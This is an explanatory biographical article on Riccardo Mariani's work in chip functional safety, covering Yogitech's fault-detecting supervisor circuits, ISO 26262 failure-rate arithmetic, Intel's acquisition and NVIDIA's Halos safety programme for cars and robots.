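# Riccardo Mariani: career in functional safety at Yogitech, Intel and NVIDIA

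## Who is Riccardo Mariani, and what is functional safety?

Riccardo Mariani is an Italian engineer who works on functional safety, the discipline of keeping electronic control systems from causing harm when they fail. He received a doctorate from the University of Pisa in 1996, was technical director of Aurelia Microelettronica, and in 2000 co-founded Yogitech, which developed functional-safety technology for chips. Intel bought Yogitech in 2016, and Mariani joined Intel. In July 2019 he moved to NVIDIA as vice president of industry safety, a new post there, as Yoshida (2019) reported in *Nvidia Poaches Intel Safety Guru*. NVIDIA now calls him head of industry safety on its author page, *Riccardo Mariani*. He also leads international working groups that write standards on functional safety and AI.

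Most of these facts come from profiles issued by his employers, by conferences and by the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. University of Bremen's *Riccardo Mariani* (an Intel-era biography) and Automotive IQ's *Dr. Riccardo Mariani* (a later conference page) describe his years at Aurelia in nearly the same words, so they amount to one account. Counts of his papers and patents differ by date. Automotive IQ credits him with more than 70 papers and "multiple patents", while IEEE Computer Society's *Riccardo Mariani*, from around 2022, lists more than 100 papers and more than 50 patents. dblp's *Riccardo Mariani*, part of an independent index of computer-science publications, lists 43 items up to April 2024. That is probably a minimum, since dblp does not cover all of electronics.

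### Pisa, Aurelia and CERN

Mariani's first degree, also from Pisa, was in electronic engineering, and his doctorate was in microelectronics. His two earliest papers listed in dblp, both from 1997, concern asynchronous circuits. Most digital chips use a clock. Each part waits for the next tick before passing on its result, and the designer sets the clock slow enough for the slowest part. In an asynchronous circuit, which has no clock, each part signals when its data is ready and waits for an acknowledgement, an exchange called a handshake. If the circuit is also delay-insensitive, it gives the right result however long any gate or wire takes.

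Asynchronous circuits usually need extra wiring. A wire with two voltage levels can carry a 0 or a 1, but it cannot also show that no data has arrived, so designers commonly use two wires for each bit. Mariani, Roncella and colleagues (1997), in *A useful application of CMOS ternary logic*, used a third voltage level as the idle state, which greatly reduced the signalling needed for the handshake. In a companion paper in the *Proceedings Third International Symposium on Advanced Research in Asynchronous Circuits and Systems*, the same four engineers added a circuit that detects when an operation has finished. They simulated a shift register and an adder, and both used less power than other asynchronous designs. This was not safety work, but detecting from a circuit's own signals whether a result is valid is close to the problems Mariani took up later.

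At Aurelia his responsibilities included the high-reliability side of projects with CERN, the particle-physics laboratory in Geneva. Neither the University of Bremen nor Automotive IQ names the projects. The closest match in dblp is a 1999 conference paper by Mariani and five others on testing a multi-chip module (several chips in one package) for high-energy physics experiments. The title does not link the module to CERN. A paper from 2000 describes a tool that imitates the effect of radiation on signal processors meant for space by injecting bit flips.

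Radiation makes electronics fail in two ways. Long exposure gradually degrades the material, so that transistors drift and eventually stop working. A single energetic particle can also leave a burst of charge in the silicon, which can flip a stored bit or upset a working circuit. Physicists call this a single-event effect. It happens by chance, even in new parts.

CERN's *Strategy*, an account of the laboratory's programme on radiation and electronics, describes a good example of the second kind. Equipment near the target of a neutrino experiment received around 100 million high-energy particles per square centimetre per year. That was too few to threaten much cumulative damage, and the equipment was fairly far from the source and partly shielded. Single-event effects still upset a microcontroller in the ventilation system, and the facility lost several months of scientific work before massive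 extra shielding solved the problem. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, also lost significant time to radiation effects in 2011. CERN first moved and shielded equipment, then began designing radiation tolerance into critical systems from the start. Mariani had left Aurelia years before these episodes, but the same physics applied in the 1990s.

### What an emergency stop has to do

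At CERN, such a failure mainly wasted time, but in a factory or a car the same flipped bit can injure someone. Suppose a robot arm has a red emergency-stop button. When a worker presses it, a circuit registers the press and control logic triggers a relay that cuts power to the motors. Stopping the arm and keeping it stopped is a *safety function*, an action that brings a machine to a safe state or keeps it there. The emergency stop is one of two examples in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a set of workshop slides by Egawa and Mariani (2022). They quote the standard IEC 61508, which defines functional safety as the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on systems like this one working correctly. Rounded edges also make the arm safer, but they aren't part of its functional safety because they have no circuit that could fail.

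The same slides distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. A *fault* is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to do its job. An *error* is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true one. A *failure* occurs when the unit stops doing what it should. In the robot, a transistor stuck in one position is a fault. If the logic reads "not pressed" while the worker is pushing the button, that is an error, and if the arm keeps moving, the safety function has failed. The transistor could be stuck for months without any effect if nobody presses the button, so safety engineers care about faults even before they cause errors.

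Faults also differ in origin. A *random hardware fault* occurs unpredictably in operation, as when a transistor wears out or a particle flips a bit. A *systematic fault* comes from a mistake in specification, design or manufacture, and every copy of the product may carry it. A second, identical chip that checks the first will catch most random faults, since the two are unlikely to break in the same way at the same moment, but it will not catch a design bug that both share. Engineers also cannot sensibly assign a failure rate to such a bug. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, a symposium paper reprinted in *In Compliance* in 2016, makes this last point about deterministic software and notes that the car standard ISO 26262 relies on disciplined development processes to keep systematic faults out.

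A system can also be dangerous when nothing has broken and the design matches its specification. Suppose a camera is meant to stop the robot whenever a person comes near, but it fails to recognise someone carrying a large box. Better fault detection in the chip would not help, because the chip is sound and the software runs as written. The system is simply not good enough at its task. Engineers call this problem SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), and the standard that covers it for road vehicles is ISO 21448. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's subject as hazards from functional insufficiencies or foreseeable misuse, including uncertain perception and unanticipated scenarios.

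### The standards and their levels

IEC 61508 is the general functional-safety standard for all industries. It covers hardware and software, sets out a safety lifecycle for a system, and treats hardware failure probabilistically. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, adapts it to road vehicles. Both standards grade safety functions by how much safety depends on them. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, and ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, with 4 and D the strictest. The ASIL depends on how badly a hazard could hurt someone, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could still avoid harm.

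Each level has a tolerable rate of dangerous failure. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares the two scales using approximate hourly rates. SIL 1 corresponds to one failure in 100,000 hours and SIL 4 to one in 100 million. ASIL A corresponds to one in a million hours, B and C to one in 10 million, and D to one in 100 million. The comparison covers only failure rates, and a part that qualifies on one scale does not automatically qualify on the other. IEC 61508 also has a separate scale for rarely used functions, which measures failures per use instead of per hour.

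Rates this small are awkward to write, so chip engineers use FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. The ASIL D figure of one failure per 100 million hours is 10 FIT.

### A worked example: 500 FIT

Suppose a car contains a chip with 500 FIT of safety-related faults, and any one of those faults could cause the dangerous event if nothing caught it. The designers add a *safety mechanism*, such as a second processor core that repeats each calculation and compares the answers. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of the dangerous failures, by failure rate, that the mechanism detects or controls. What slips past it is the residual rate:

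residual rate = total rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

With 90% coverage, 50 of the 500 FIT remain (500 × 0.10). Raising coverage to 99% leaves 5 FIT (500 × 0.01), a tenth as much.

ISO 26262 sets a target for the rate at which random hardware failures lead to the hazard. It also sets one for the *single-point fault metric*, which measures how much of the safety-related failure rate cannot cause the hazard by itself. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on tools for building safety arguments, uses the metric to check a hardware design. In formula:

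single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) / total rate

Single-point faults are those with no safety mechanism against them. This example has none, so the metric is 1 − 50/500 = 90% in the first case and 1 − 5/500 = 99% in the second. The table compares both results with the targets in *Functional Safety Verification For ISO 26262*, a tutorial by Rich, Mahatme and Nitzan, engineers from NVIDIA and the design-software company Synopsys.

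| Level | Failure-rate target | Single-point fault metric target | Chip with 90% coverage (50 FIT) | Chip with 99% coverage (5 FIT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASIL B | 100 FIT | at least 90% | meets both | meets both |
| ASIL C | 100 FIT | at least 97% | meets the rate, misses the metric | meets both |
| ASIL D | 10 FIT | at least 99% | misses both | meets both |

According to In Compliance, the failure-rate target is required at levels C and D but only recommended at B. A chip can meet one target and miss the other because the metric is a ratio. At level D, a chip with 5,000 FIT and 99% coverage would pass the metric but still leave 50 FIT, five times the permitted rate. A small chip with 50 FIT and 90% coverage would leave only 5 FIT, which is within the limit, but would fail the metric because its coverage is too low.

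In Compliance assumes a useful life of 9,500 operating hours for a car. Over that time, the dangerous event would occur in roughly one car in 2,100 at 50 FIT and one in 21,000 at 5 FIT. With no safety mechanism, it would occur in about one in 210.

The example understates the coverage the chip needs, partly because it gives the chip the whole failure budget, although the target applies to the complete system, including sensors and actuators. *Making autonomous cars safer one chip at a time*, a tutorial from the chip-design conference DVCon, divides a budget of 10 FIT among elements that get less than 1 FIT or even less than 0.1 FIT each. If this chip's share were 1 FIT, it would need 99.8% coverage. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a less strict case, in which a ready-made control unit uses 3 FIT and leaves the rest for other hardware.

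It also assumes that the system reaches a safe state in time whenever the mechanism detects a fault, and that the mechanism itself never breaks. In Compliance works through a power-steering example where the second assumption matters. One failure in the steering motor's drive circuit, at 28 FIT, could make the car steer on its own. A check on the motor current catches 90% of these failures and opens a relay to cut the power, which leaves 2.8 FIT. The other 25.2 FIT are harmless only as long as the check and the relay work. If the relay is already stuck closed, the check cannot stop the motor, so the designers add a test of the relay each time the car starts. ISO 26262 has another measure for such hidden faults, the latent fault metric, which the 500 FIT example leaves out. Its targets are 60%, 80% and 90% at levels B, C and D.

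Design bugs are missing from the sum as well, since the 500 FIT count random faults only.

The coverage figure is usually the weakest number in the calculation. The 90% for the steering check is an estimate based on an annex to ISO 26262, not a measurement of that circuit. Engineers can test such an estimate through fault injection, in which they insert faults into a simulated design one at a time and count how many the safety mechanism catches. According to Rich and colleagues, ISO 26262 recommends this at levels A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. The failure rates are uncertain too. In Compliance warns that the underlying data on components vary widely, and that analysts tend to treat events as independent when observation would show they are correlated. Automated vehicles also need hardware several orders of magnitude more powerful than traditional car controllers, and according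 to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, many of the standard's detailed techniques become very burdensome or even impossible to carry out on such hardware.

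## How did Yogitech's technology detect faults in chips?

Yogitech put a small checking circuit, called a supervisor, beside each main part of a chip. The supervisor for the processor repeated the safety-relevant part of the processor's work and raised an alarm when the results differed. Engineers analysed the design register by register to decide what was safety-relevant and to show a certifier that the chip would catch enough faults. Yogitech sold the circuits and the analysis together as faultRobust.

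Yogitech started in 2000 and was based in the Pisa area. IT History Society describes it as a designer of digital and mixed-signal chips with an office in Nice and share capital of 450,000 euros. Its owners were its founders and financial partners, including a Tuscan venture fund and Pisa's chamber of commerce. The society's profile lists Silvano Motto, the chief executive, as the only founder, and *Yogitech*, a chapter in a 2019 Italian book, also credits him with building the company. Mariani's own biographies, such as the one from the University of Bremen, list him as co-founder and chief technology officer. He was an inventor on both patents described below and first author of the main papers.

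### More chips, more faults

In the mid-2000s, a car could have 50 or more microcontrollers, which are small computers on single chips, running its airbags, brakes and engine control, according to Design & Reuse's *Fault-robust microcontrollers allow automotive technology convergence*. Carmakers wanted faster processors and more memory, but newer manufacturing processes made both more prone to errors caused by cosmic rays. IEC 61508 required evidence that safety electronics would detect their own faults, but its requirements mostly concerned complete systems. In 2007, Mariani, Boschi and Colucci pointed out in *Using an innovative SoC-level FMEA methodology to design in compliance with IEC61508* that engineers had no established way to apply those requirements inside a chip. ISO 26262 was still at an early stage.

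*Simplifying SIL3 MCU safety architectures in automotive applications according to IEC61508 norm* (Motto and Lorenzini, 2008) gave rough failure rates for different kinds of fault. Each memory bit flips at a rate between 0.0001 and 0.01 FIT, while each logic gate breaks permanently at 0.00001 FIT or less. Since 48 kilobytes of memory hold about 393,000 bits, their combined rate is between 39 and 3,900 FIT. A hundred thousand gates add at most 1 FIT of permanent faults. Many of the flips would be harmless, but ASIL D permits a rate of 10 FIT for the complete system.

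### Dividing the chip into zones

Yogitech's analysis was a form of FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), in which engineers list how each part can fail and the effects of each failure. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of transistors, so most analysts treated the chip as a black box and took a failure rate from its manufacturer. Mariani patented a "white-box" alternative, *Method for performing failure mode and effects analysis of an integrated circuit* (2011), in which software reads the circuit description and divides it into zones.

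Most zones are registers, which hold a value from one clock tick to the next. The logic between them computes the next value. A stuck gate, a short between two wires and a particle strike in that logic can all cause the same wrong value in a register. A fault that never reaches a register or an output does no harm. Engineers can therefore work through a list of registers instead of every possible fault. Inputs, outputs, clock lines and whole sub-blocks can also be zones. Some faults, especially those in the clock or power supply, affect several zones at once, so the software records which zones share gates.

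For each zone, the software combines the number of gates feeding it with the failure rate per gate. An engineer then estimates what share of the failures is dangerous, how often the zone is in use, and how many of the dangerous failures the planned safety mechanisms would detect. IEC 61508 caps the coverage that an engineer may claim for each technique. A spreadsheet ranks the zones by how critical they are and computes diagnostic coverage and the *safe failure fraction*, which limits the SIL a component can reach:

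safe failure fraction = (safe failure rate + detected dangerous failure rate) / total failure rate

A component with no redundant channel needs a safe failure fraction of at least 99% for SIL 3, meaning that at least 99% of its failures must be either harmless or detected. This is easier to reach than 99% diagnostic coverage, because harmless failures count towards the 99%. If half of all failures are harmless, detecting 98% of the dangerous ones is enough. Overestimating the harmless share therefore makes the chip look safer than it is.

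The method checks such estimates by fault injection. A simulator runs an intact copy of the design and a faulty copy on the same workload, and software records whether their outputs differ and whether an alarm goes off. Mariani and colleagues required the workload to switch at least 99% of the wires and gates by default, since a fault in an idle part of the circuit would have no visible effect. If the measured shares did not match those in the spreadsheet, the engineers had to revise the spreadsheet.

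Their example was a memory sub-system with about 170 zones. It already had an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits so that the circuit can repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two, but its safe failure fraction was only around 95%. Apart from the memory cells, the weak points included the decoder that checks the code, the registers that hold addresses, and the buffer for data waiting to be written. The engineers extended the code to cover addresses, added parity bits to the buffer and redundant checkers to the decoder, and used start-up software to test parts of the memory controller. The fraction rose to 99.38%, so undetected dangerous failures fell from about 5% of all failures to 0.62%. The team also ran the fault-injection checks, but did not publish a measured fraction to compare with the estimate.

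### The supervisors and their checks

*A Platform-Based Technology for Fault-Robust SoC Design* (Mariani, 2006) describes supervisors for the processor, memory, bus and peripherals. They send alarms over a separate network, so a fault in the chip's ordinary wiring should not block the alarms. The memory supervisor requires 1,000 to 6,500 gates and 3% to 30% extra storage. It can also scrub the memory, which means scanning it in the background and repairing single flipped bits before a second flip makes the word unrepairable. According to Mariani, the supervisor reduces the memory's failure rate by a factor of between a thousand and a billion, depending on the options, a range too wide to be very useful for any particular chip.

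A processor is harder to check than a memory. A memory should return what it received, whereas a processor produces new values. Mariani, Chiavacci and Motto (2005), in *Dependable microcontroller, method for designing a dependable microcontroller and computer program product*, a patent application first filed in 2003, propose a separate fault-handling processor that can make six kinds of check:

- Data shadowing. The supervisor keeps its own copy of the processor's registers and of selected variables. When the processor sends a register's contents to memory, the supervisor compares them with its copy.
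- Code and flow signatures. Before the program runs, a compiler cuts it into blocks that contain no jumps, computes a signature from the instructions in each block, and records which blocks may follow one another. The supervisor recomputes the signatures as the program runs, so it can detect both a corrupted instruction and a jump to the wrong place.
- Data legality. A variable has to stay between a minimum and a maximum and change by no more than a set amount per step. Only certain tasks may use it, at certain times.
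- Address legality. The supervisor raises an exception when a task reaches into memory that belongs to another task.
- Arithmetic. A reduced copy of the arithmetic unit repeats each calculation on shortened numbers, for example the remainders after division by three.
- Mode and interrupts. The supervisor checks that the processor is in the right operating mode and accepts interrupts only when it should.

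The arithmetic check compares remainders after division by three. If the processor adds 14 and 9, their remainders are 2 and 0, which add up to 2, and the correct answer, 23, also leaves 2. One flipped bit changes the answer by a power of two, which is never a multiple of three, so the remainder always changes. Two flipped bits can escape detection. For example, 20 differs from 23 in two bits but also leaves 2.

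The supervisor can also fail, so at power-on it tests its own memory and circuits first, then the processor's, then the peripherals and buses. Peripherals get simpler checks, which engineers derive from the rules they already use to verify a design. One such rule is that a signal may not change more than three clock cycles after another signal does.

### One flipped bit, from fault to detection

Suppose an anti-lock brake controller loads a wheel speed of 40 (00101000 in binary) into a register. The supervisor copies the value. A particle then flips the second bit from the left, which is worth 64, so the register holds 104. The error has no effect until an instruction uses the register.

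The next instruction adds 5, and the processor gets 109 instead of 45. The supervisor's own copy of the register still holds 40. Divided by 3, 40 and 5 leave remainders of 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so the correct answer should be divisible by 3. The processor's 109 leaves a remainder of 1, so the supervisor raises an exception. If the program had sent the register straight to memory, the shadow comparison would have found 104 where the copy had 40. Depending on how the designers set it up, the supervisor can then restore the value, restart from the last good block, or stop the processor and put the brake actuator in a safe state.

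If the bit had flipped in memory before the load, the register and its copy would both have held 104, and neither check would have detected the error. The memory's error-correcting code should repair such a flip. Without that code, the supervisor could still detect it if the designers had shadowed the wheel-speed variable or limited how fast it may change.

### Comparison with lockstep

The usual alternative is lockstep, in which two identical processors run the same program and a comparator checks that their outputs agree. Ward-Foxton, in *Safety critical MCUs what if things go wrong*, describes it as one of the most common techniques in car microcontrollers. Its main advantage is that designers don't have to work out in advance which signals matter. Kottke and Steininger designed a lockstep scheme that treats the processors as black boxes, so their results hold for any core. Because the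 comparator can also fail, they made it self-checking and reported that its self-checking covered 100% of stuck-at faults, in which a signal stays fixed at 0 or 1.

Mariani objected to lockstep's cost and lack of diversity. Identical cores share design bugs, and a disturbance in the power supply can cause the same error in both at once, which the comparator cannot detect. Chip designers reduce this risk with separate supplies, guard rings and a time offset between the cores. IFA, Germany's institute for occupational safety, supported a proposal to include measures for such multi-channel chips in the second edition of IEC 61508. Yogitech's supervisor had its own circuitry and timing, so it was less likely to fail in the same way as the processor. Motto and Lorenzini put the common-cause factor, an estimate of how likely both circuits are to fail together, at 25% or less without special layout.

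The best-documented advantage was size, though nearly all the figures are Yogitech's own. Mariani reported that the supervisor for ARM's ARM968 processor needed 20% to 40% of the processor's gate count. Yogitech estimated 34% for the smaller ARM Cortex-M3 in 2008. It put lockstep's overhead at 169%, with 100% for the second core and 69% for the comparator, a watchdog timer and layout precautions. On these estimates, the supervisor's overhead was one fifth of lockstep's, the ratio that Motto and Lorenzini quoted. But the 69% was Yogitech's estimate for a rival design, and without it the supervisor's overhead would be about a third of lockstep's. The Japanese chipmaker Toshiba later built a Cortex-M3 version. Electronic Specifier's *Toshiba announces implementation of functional safety concept on MCU* describes the supervisor as "up to 58% smaller" than the main core, or at least 42% of the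 core's size, and 42% is about a quarter of Yogitech's figure for lockstep.

There is less evidence on coverage and speed. Mariani wrote that the ARM968 demonstrator could reach SIL 3, which implies a safe failure fraction of at least 99%, but he gave no measured coverage for the processor. Yogitech also argued that its supervisor detected faults sooner than a lockstep comparator, because the supervisor watched signals inside the processor, while a comparator has to wait for an error to reach the outputs. This is plausible, but neither Mariani's 2006 paper nor the 2007 FMEA paper gives a detection time in clock cycles.

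The smaller circuit also required more preparation, because Yogitech had to repeat its analysis for every new processor and needed the processor's maker to expose internal signals. If the analysis missed something important, the supervisor would fail to detect it, whereas lockstep compares all the outputs regardless. Mariani's design included a monitor that reported when the running software violated the assumptions of the analysis.

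A single supervisor cannot take over from a failed processor. A plain lockstep pair has a similar problem, since the comparator can detect that the cores disagree but not which one is right. Mariani suggested giving each of two processors its own supervisor, which would identify the faulty one and let the other carry on. A later spacecraft design co-authored by Benini lets cores lock together for checking or work separately, which weakens the cost objection to lockstep.

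Both approaches can miss software bugs, because the checking circuit follows the same instructions as the processor. On the first Ariane 5 flight in 1996, the main and backup guidance computers ran the same software and hit the same bug, and the rocket was lost. Yogitech's legality checks might catch some bad values, but only where someone had set the right limits.

### What reached the market

Yogitech built its first processor supervisor in 2006, for the ARM968, and demonstrated it with a Philips microcontroller. *Cost-effective Approach to Error Detection for an Embedded Automotive Platform* (Mariani, Vittorelli and Fuhrmann, 2006) presented early results on costs and benefits from a Philips platform. The ARM968 supervisor never reached the market. The Cortex-M3 suited the technology better because it was much smaller and ARM had designed it for microcontrollers. In 2008 ARM announced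 a revised Cortex-M3 with an optional port that exposed 130 internal signals to Yogitech's supervisor.

By May of that year Yogitech had sold three licences for its memory supervisor, one for the bus supervisor and one for the Cortex-M3 supervisor. The buyers were all still developing their chips and chose to remain anonymous. Toshiba is the only company publicly known to have built the processor supervisor into a chip. It announced a test chip for selected partners in January 2010 (*Toshiba certifies ARM Cortex M3*, 2010), but it is unclear whether a production version followed. NXP, formerly the chip division of Philips, was a partner but not necessarily a customer. It took part in a reference project that assessed the memory supervisor for NXP's 32-bit car microcontrollers (Mariani, Colucci and Fuhrmann, *Safety Integrity of Memory Sub-Systems in Automotive Microcontrollers*, 2007).

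The closest thing to an independent assessment came from TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. It supervised the development of the FMEA method and then approved it, and it also certified the memory supervisor. By 2008 Yogitech was advertising TÜV SÜD certification for every supervisor it delivered. These certificates covered the reusable circuit designs, or semiconductor IP, that Yogitech licensed. A chipmaker still had to certify the finished chip. Motto and Lorenzini outlined a process for this that required a concept report, three technical reports and a final analysis. Their ARM968 design had the concept report, which described SIL 3 as "achievable". Toshiba's test chip had Technical Report I, so the headline about certification was premature. No outside laboratory appears to have published its own measurements of the processor supervisor's coverage or size.

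Patent examiners assessed novelty, not performance, and reached mixed results. The European search report for *Dependable microcontroller* classified three earlier American documents as prior art that could each undermine a claim on its own. The United States granted a patent in 2008 and Japan granted two, in 2012 and 2014, but the patent-family record lists no European grant.

Yogitech also sold software that tests a processor without a dedicated supervisor circuit. The company announced test libraries for five series of STMicroelectronics chips, developed with the manufacturer (eeNews Europe, *Software test libraries for STM32 microcontrollers boost functional safety*). The Register's *Chipzilla gets into the car silicon caper* (2016) described Yogitech's business as helping chip designers obtain industry certifications. When Intel (2016) announced its purchase of Yogitech that April, FinSMEs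 listed the analysis method, design tools and training among the company's product lines.

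## What has Mariani done at Intel and NVIDIA?

Mariani spent three years at Intel, where he oversaw functional-safety strategy for chips in cars and industrial machines. Since 2019 he has led industry safety at NVIDIA. He drives work on Halos, a safety programme for self-driving cars and robots, and is the named contact for a laboratory that inspects other companies' products. His share in the results is hard to establish because both companies mostly announce safety work under their own names.

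### Intel buys Yogitech

Intel announced the purchase on 5 April 2016. Ken Caviasca, a vice president in its Internet of Things (IoT) Group, which handled computing for connected machines and sensors, explained why in a blog post. Customers had used such systems to collect data and help people make decisions, and were starting to let machines act on the data directly. Caviasca wrote that these customers required functional safety, and named driver assistance, robotics and autonomous machines as the areas Intel wanted to win. Intel estimated that 30% of the IoT market would need functional safety by 2020, but Caviasca did not explain how it reached that figure or whether it was a share of devices or revenue.

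*Intel Bulking Up Safety and Security of Self-Driving Car Efforts* (Pressman, 2016) reported that Yogitech already worked with Texas Instruments, ARM, Toshiba, Fujitsu and STMicroelectronics, all competitors of Intel. Caviasca did not say what would happen to that work. Intel did not disclose what it paid for Yogitech.

Mariani became Intel's chief functional safety technologist and an Intel Fellow, a senior technical rank. He oversaw strategies and technologies for products that had to combine functional safety, high reliability and high performance, such as those for autonomous driving. The biography from the University of Bremen gives a Pisa address, so he seems to have stayed in Italy. It is unclear how much of faultRobust ended up in Intel's processors, because the biography names no particular chip and Caviasca had declined to discuss product plans.

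### A new post at NVIDIA

In the trade publication EE Times on 18 July 2019, Yoshida saw Mariani's move as the start of a competition to hire safety experts, like the one already under way for AI specialists. NVIDIA created the post to get "an overarching safety view across multiple domains and technologies". In practice, this has meant cars first and then robots.

His later title, head of industry safety, does not seem to mark a change of job. NVIDIA used it in January 2025 and went back to "vice president of industry safety" two months later. In December 2026 NVIDIA still listed him as head of industry safety on its author page. The company credits him there with driving Halos and its Technical Compliance and Certification team, and with developing safety strategies, architecture and products for its AI platforms.

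### Why Xavier and Orin each have two safety levels

After Mariani arrived, two of NVIDIA's car chips completed assessments by TÜV SÜD, the German company that had certified Yogitech's designs. Both are systems-on-a-chip (SoCs), which put processors, memory controllers and other parts of a computer on one piece of silicon. The older one, Xavier, has 9 billion transistors and six types of processor. According to Hicok's *NVIDIA Xavier Achieves Industry First with Expert Safety Assessment*, TÜV SÜD looked first at how NVIDIA had developed the chip, then at its architecture, and finally at the finished product. The audit covered 1,400 internal work products, such as plans, analyses and test records.

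TÜV SÜD found that Xavier met ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL C for random hardware faults. NVIDIA's *Safe Travels* dates this finding to 2020. NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* (April 2023) lists Xavier's successor, Orin, at ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B for random hardware faults.

One chip can hold two levels because assessors need different evidence for each kind of fault. For systematic faults, they check whether the developers worked carefully enough to prevent design mistakes. For random faults, they look at failure rates and the share of faults that the safety mechanisms catch. Levels B and C have the same failure-rate target, so Xavier's higher level reflects stricter requirements for catching faults. The published results give only the levels, not how close either chip came to the next one.

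The combination of D and B makes sense because a carmaker can make up for limited coverage of random faults by adding hardware, such as a second computer that checks the first or takes over from it. The complete system still has to meet the ASIL D targets, but the chip does not have to meet them alone. But a second Orin would have the same design bugs, so the development process has to meet the strictest level from the start.

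TÜV SÜD assessed Orin as a "safety element out of context", according to *DRIVE Orin achieves safety certification for ISO26262*, a post on a robotics forum. This means that NVIDIA developed the chip without a particular car in mind. It had to make assumptions about the car, such as that something would respond when the chip raised an alarm, and the carmaker has to ensure that those assumptions hold. An ASIL D result for a chip is therefore weak evidence that a car is safe if its maker did not follow the chip's manual.

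Mariani was in charge of industry safety at NVIDIA when TÜV SÜD completed its assessments of Xavier and Orin, but that is not enough to credit him with the results. Neither Hicok's article on Xavier nor NVIDIA's announcement on Orin mentions him, and NVIDIA had unveiled Xavier before he joined.

### Halos for cars

His connection to Halos is much better documented. NVIDIA launched it in March 2025, largely by bringing existing products and research under one name. It has three layers:

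- Platform safety covers the chip, the DriveOS operating system and the reference design that connects them to a car's sensors.
- Algorithmic safety covers the driving software, the data that trains it and the simulations that test it.
- Ecosystem safety covers safety datasets, procedures for deploying and monitoring software, and the inspection of partners' products.

The algorithmic layer deals with a problem that Yogitech's supervisors could not have solved. Older self-driving software has separate parts that detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, so engineers can specify and test each part. An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into a path. Marco Pavone, NVIDIA's lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, said at the launch that such systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", meaning that engineers can no longer verify the whole by verifying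 its parts. In response, NVIDIA combines end-to-end models with conventional modules and tests them heavily in simulation. NVIDIA's vehicle safety report treats a missed pedestrian as a SOTIF problem, which requires perception failures to be rare enough even when every chip works.

Mariani's claims at the launch were fairly modest. He presented Halos as a set of elements that partners could choose from, and said that it "complements existing safety practices and can potentially accelerate standardization and regulatory compliance". NVIDIA's publicity relied more on totals, such as 15,000 engineering years invested in vehicle safety, which is a measure of effort. Its counts of safety mechanisms are not much more informative. It reported "thousands" in Xavier, "hundreds" in the Halos car chip and over 22,000 in a later robot computer, so it must be counting different things, and none of these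 numbers gives the diagnostic coverage.

In October 2026 NVIDIA added Halos SAFE, a framework for evaluating how well a self-driving system drives. *英伟达推出自动驾驶安全评估框架* (2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Jiemian News (界面新闻), describes a single process that combines simulation, tests on real hardware, road tests and monitoring of cars in use. Standard scenarios and numerical measures are supposed to give regulators traceable evidence. That month NVIDIA showed its European projects in Berlin with partners including Mercedes-Benz, Volvo Cars and Volkswagen's van division. Potter pointed out in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the projects was yet a full commercial service on public roads and that most still needed regulatory approval.

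### Halos for robots

NVIDIA extended Halos to robots on 22 June 2026. Factories have traditionally kept robots in cages or made them stop when a person comes near. This works poorly for humanoid robots that share a workspace with people. *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证*, a report by 杨 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, quotes Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, who argued that making a robot too weak to hurt anyone would also make it too weak to do useful work. Agility was the first company to adopt Halos for robots. Its humanoid, Digit, works for customers including Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm, according to Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*.

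The robot version uses the IGX Thor computer. Part of its chip, the Functional Safety Island, has its own power, clocks and connections, so that a fault in the main processors should not disable it. NVIDIA describes the island as capable of SIL 3. At launch, the operating software was available only through early access.

NVIDIA's most detailed example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors often mistake the cargo or the walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. Fixed cameras can give it a better view:

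1. AI software tracks people and forklifts in the camera images and reports events, such as a worker entering the loading area.
2. A second program combines reports from several cameras, keeps those with high confidence and discards any that arrive too late.
3. A decision program on the Functional Safety Island temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard safety system if the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty. It switches the system back on when a worker enters.
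4. A monitor checks the images for problems such as a blocked camera, poor light or conditions unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the decision program also restores the onboard system.

The isolated island protects the decision program from faults elsewhere in the chip, and the monitor handles bad images. It is harder to protect against the AI missing a worker in a good image, because the forklift's own safety system may then be off. Using several camera angles makes this less likely. The confidence threshold also needs to be set carefully, because discarding an uncertain sighting of a person would make the system less safe. TÜV Rheinland, another German testing company, has inspected the example as a safety concept, an earlier stage than certifying a working forklift.

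### From a partner's product to a certificate

Halos depends on other companies using the platform correctly, and the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab checks whether they do. NVIDIA opened the lab in January 2025 under another name, with Continental and Sony's semiconductor business among the first participants. Mariani said at the time that it would inspect whether partners had correctly integrated their products with NVIDIA's safety and cybersecurity requirements. The lab started with cars, and in June 2025 ANAB, the American board that accredits it, widened its scope to industrial, robotic and agricultural machines (ANAB, 2025). A year later the lab had 43 members, 23 of them in robotics, 16 in cars and four in both.

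NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* describes the lab's inspection process. If a company asks the lab to inspect a warehouse robot built around IGX Thor, the inspectors hand over detailed checklists at a first meeting. They then carry out a series of audits, each ending with a list of open points. After the audits, the lab issues a report and, if the product passes, an inspection certificate. The company may then take both to an outside certification agency. NVIDIA lists TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, SGS, exida, CERTX and UL Solutions.

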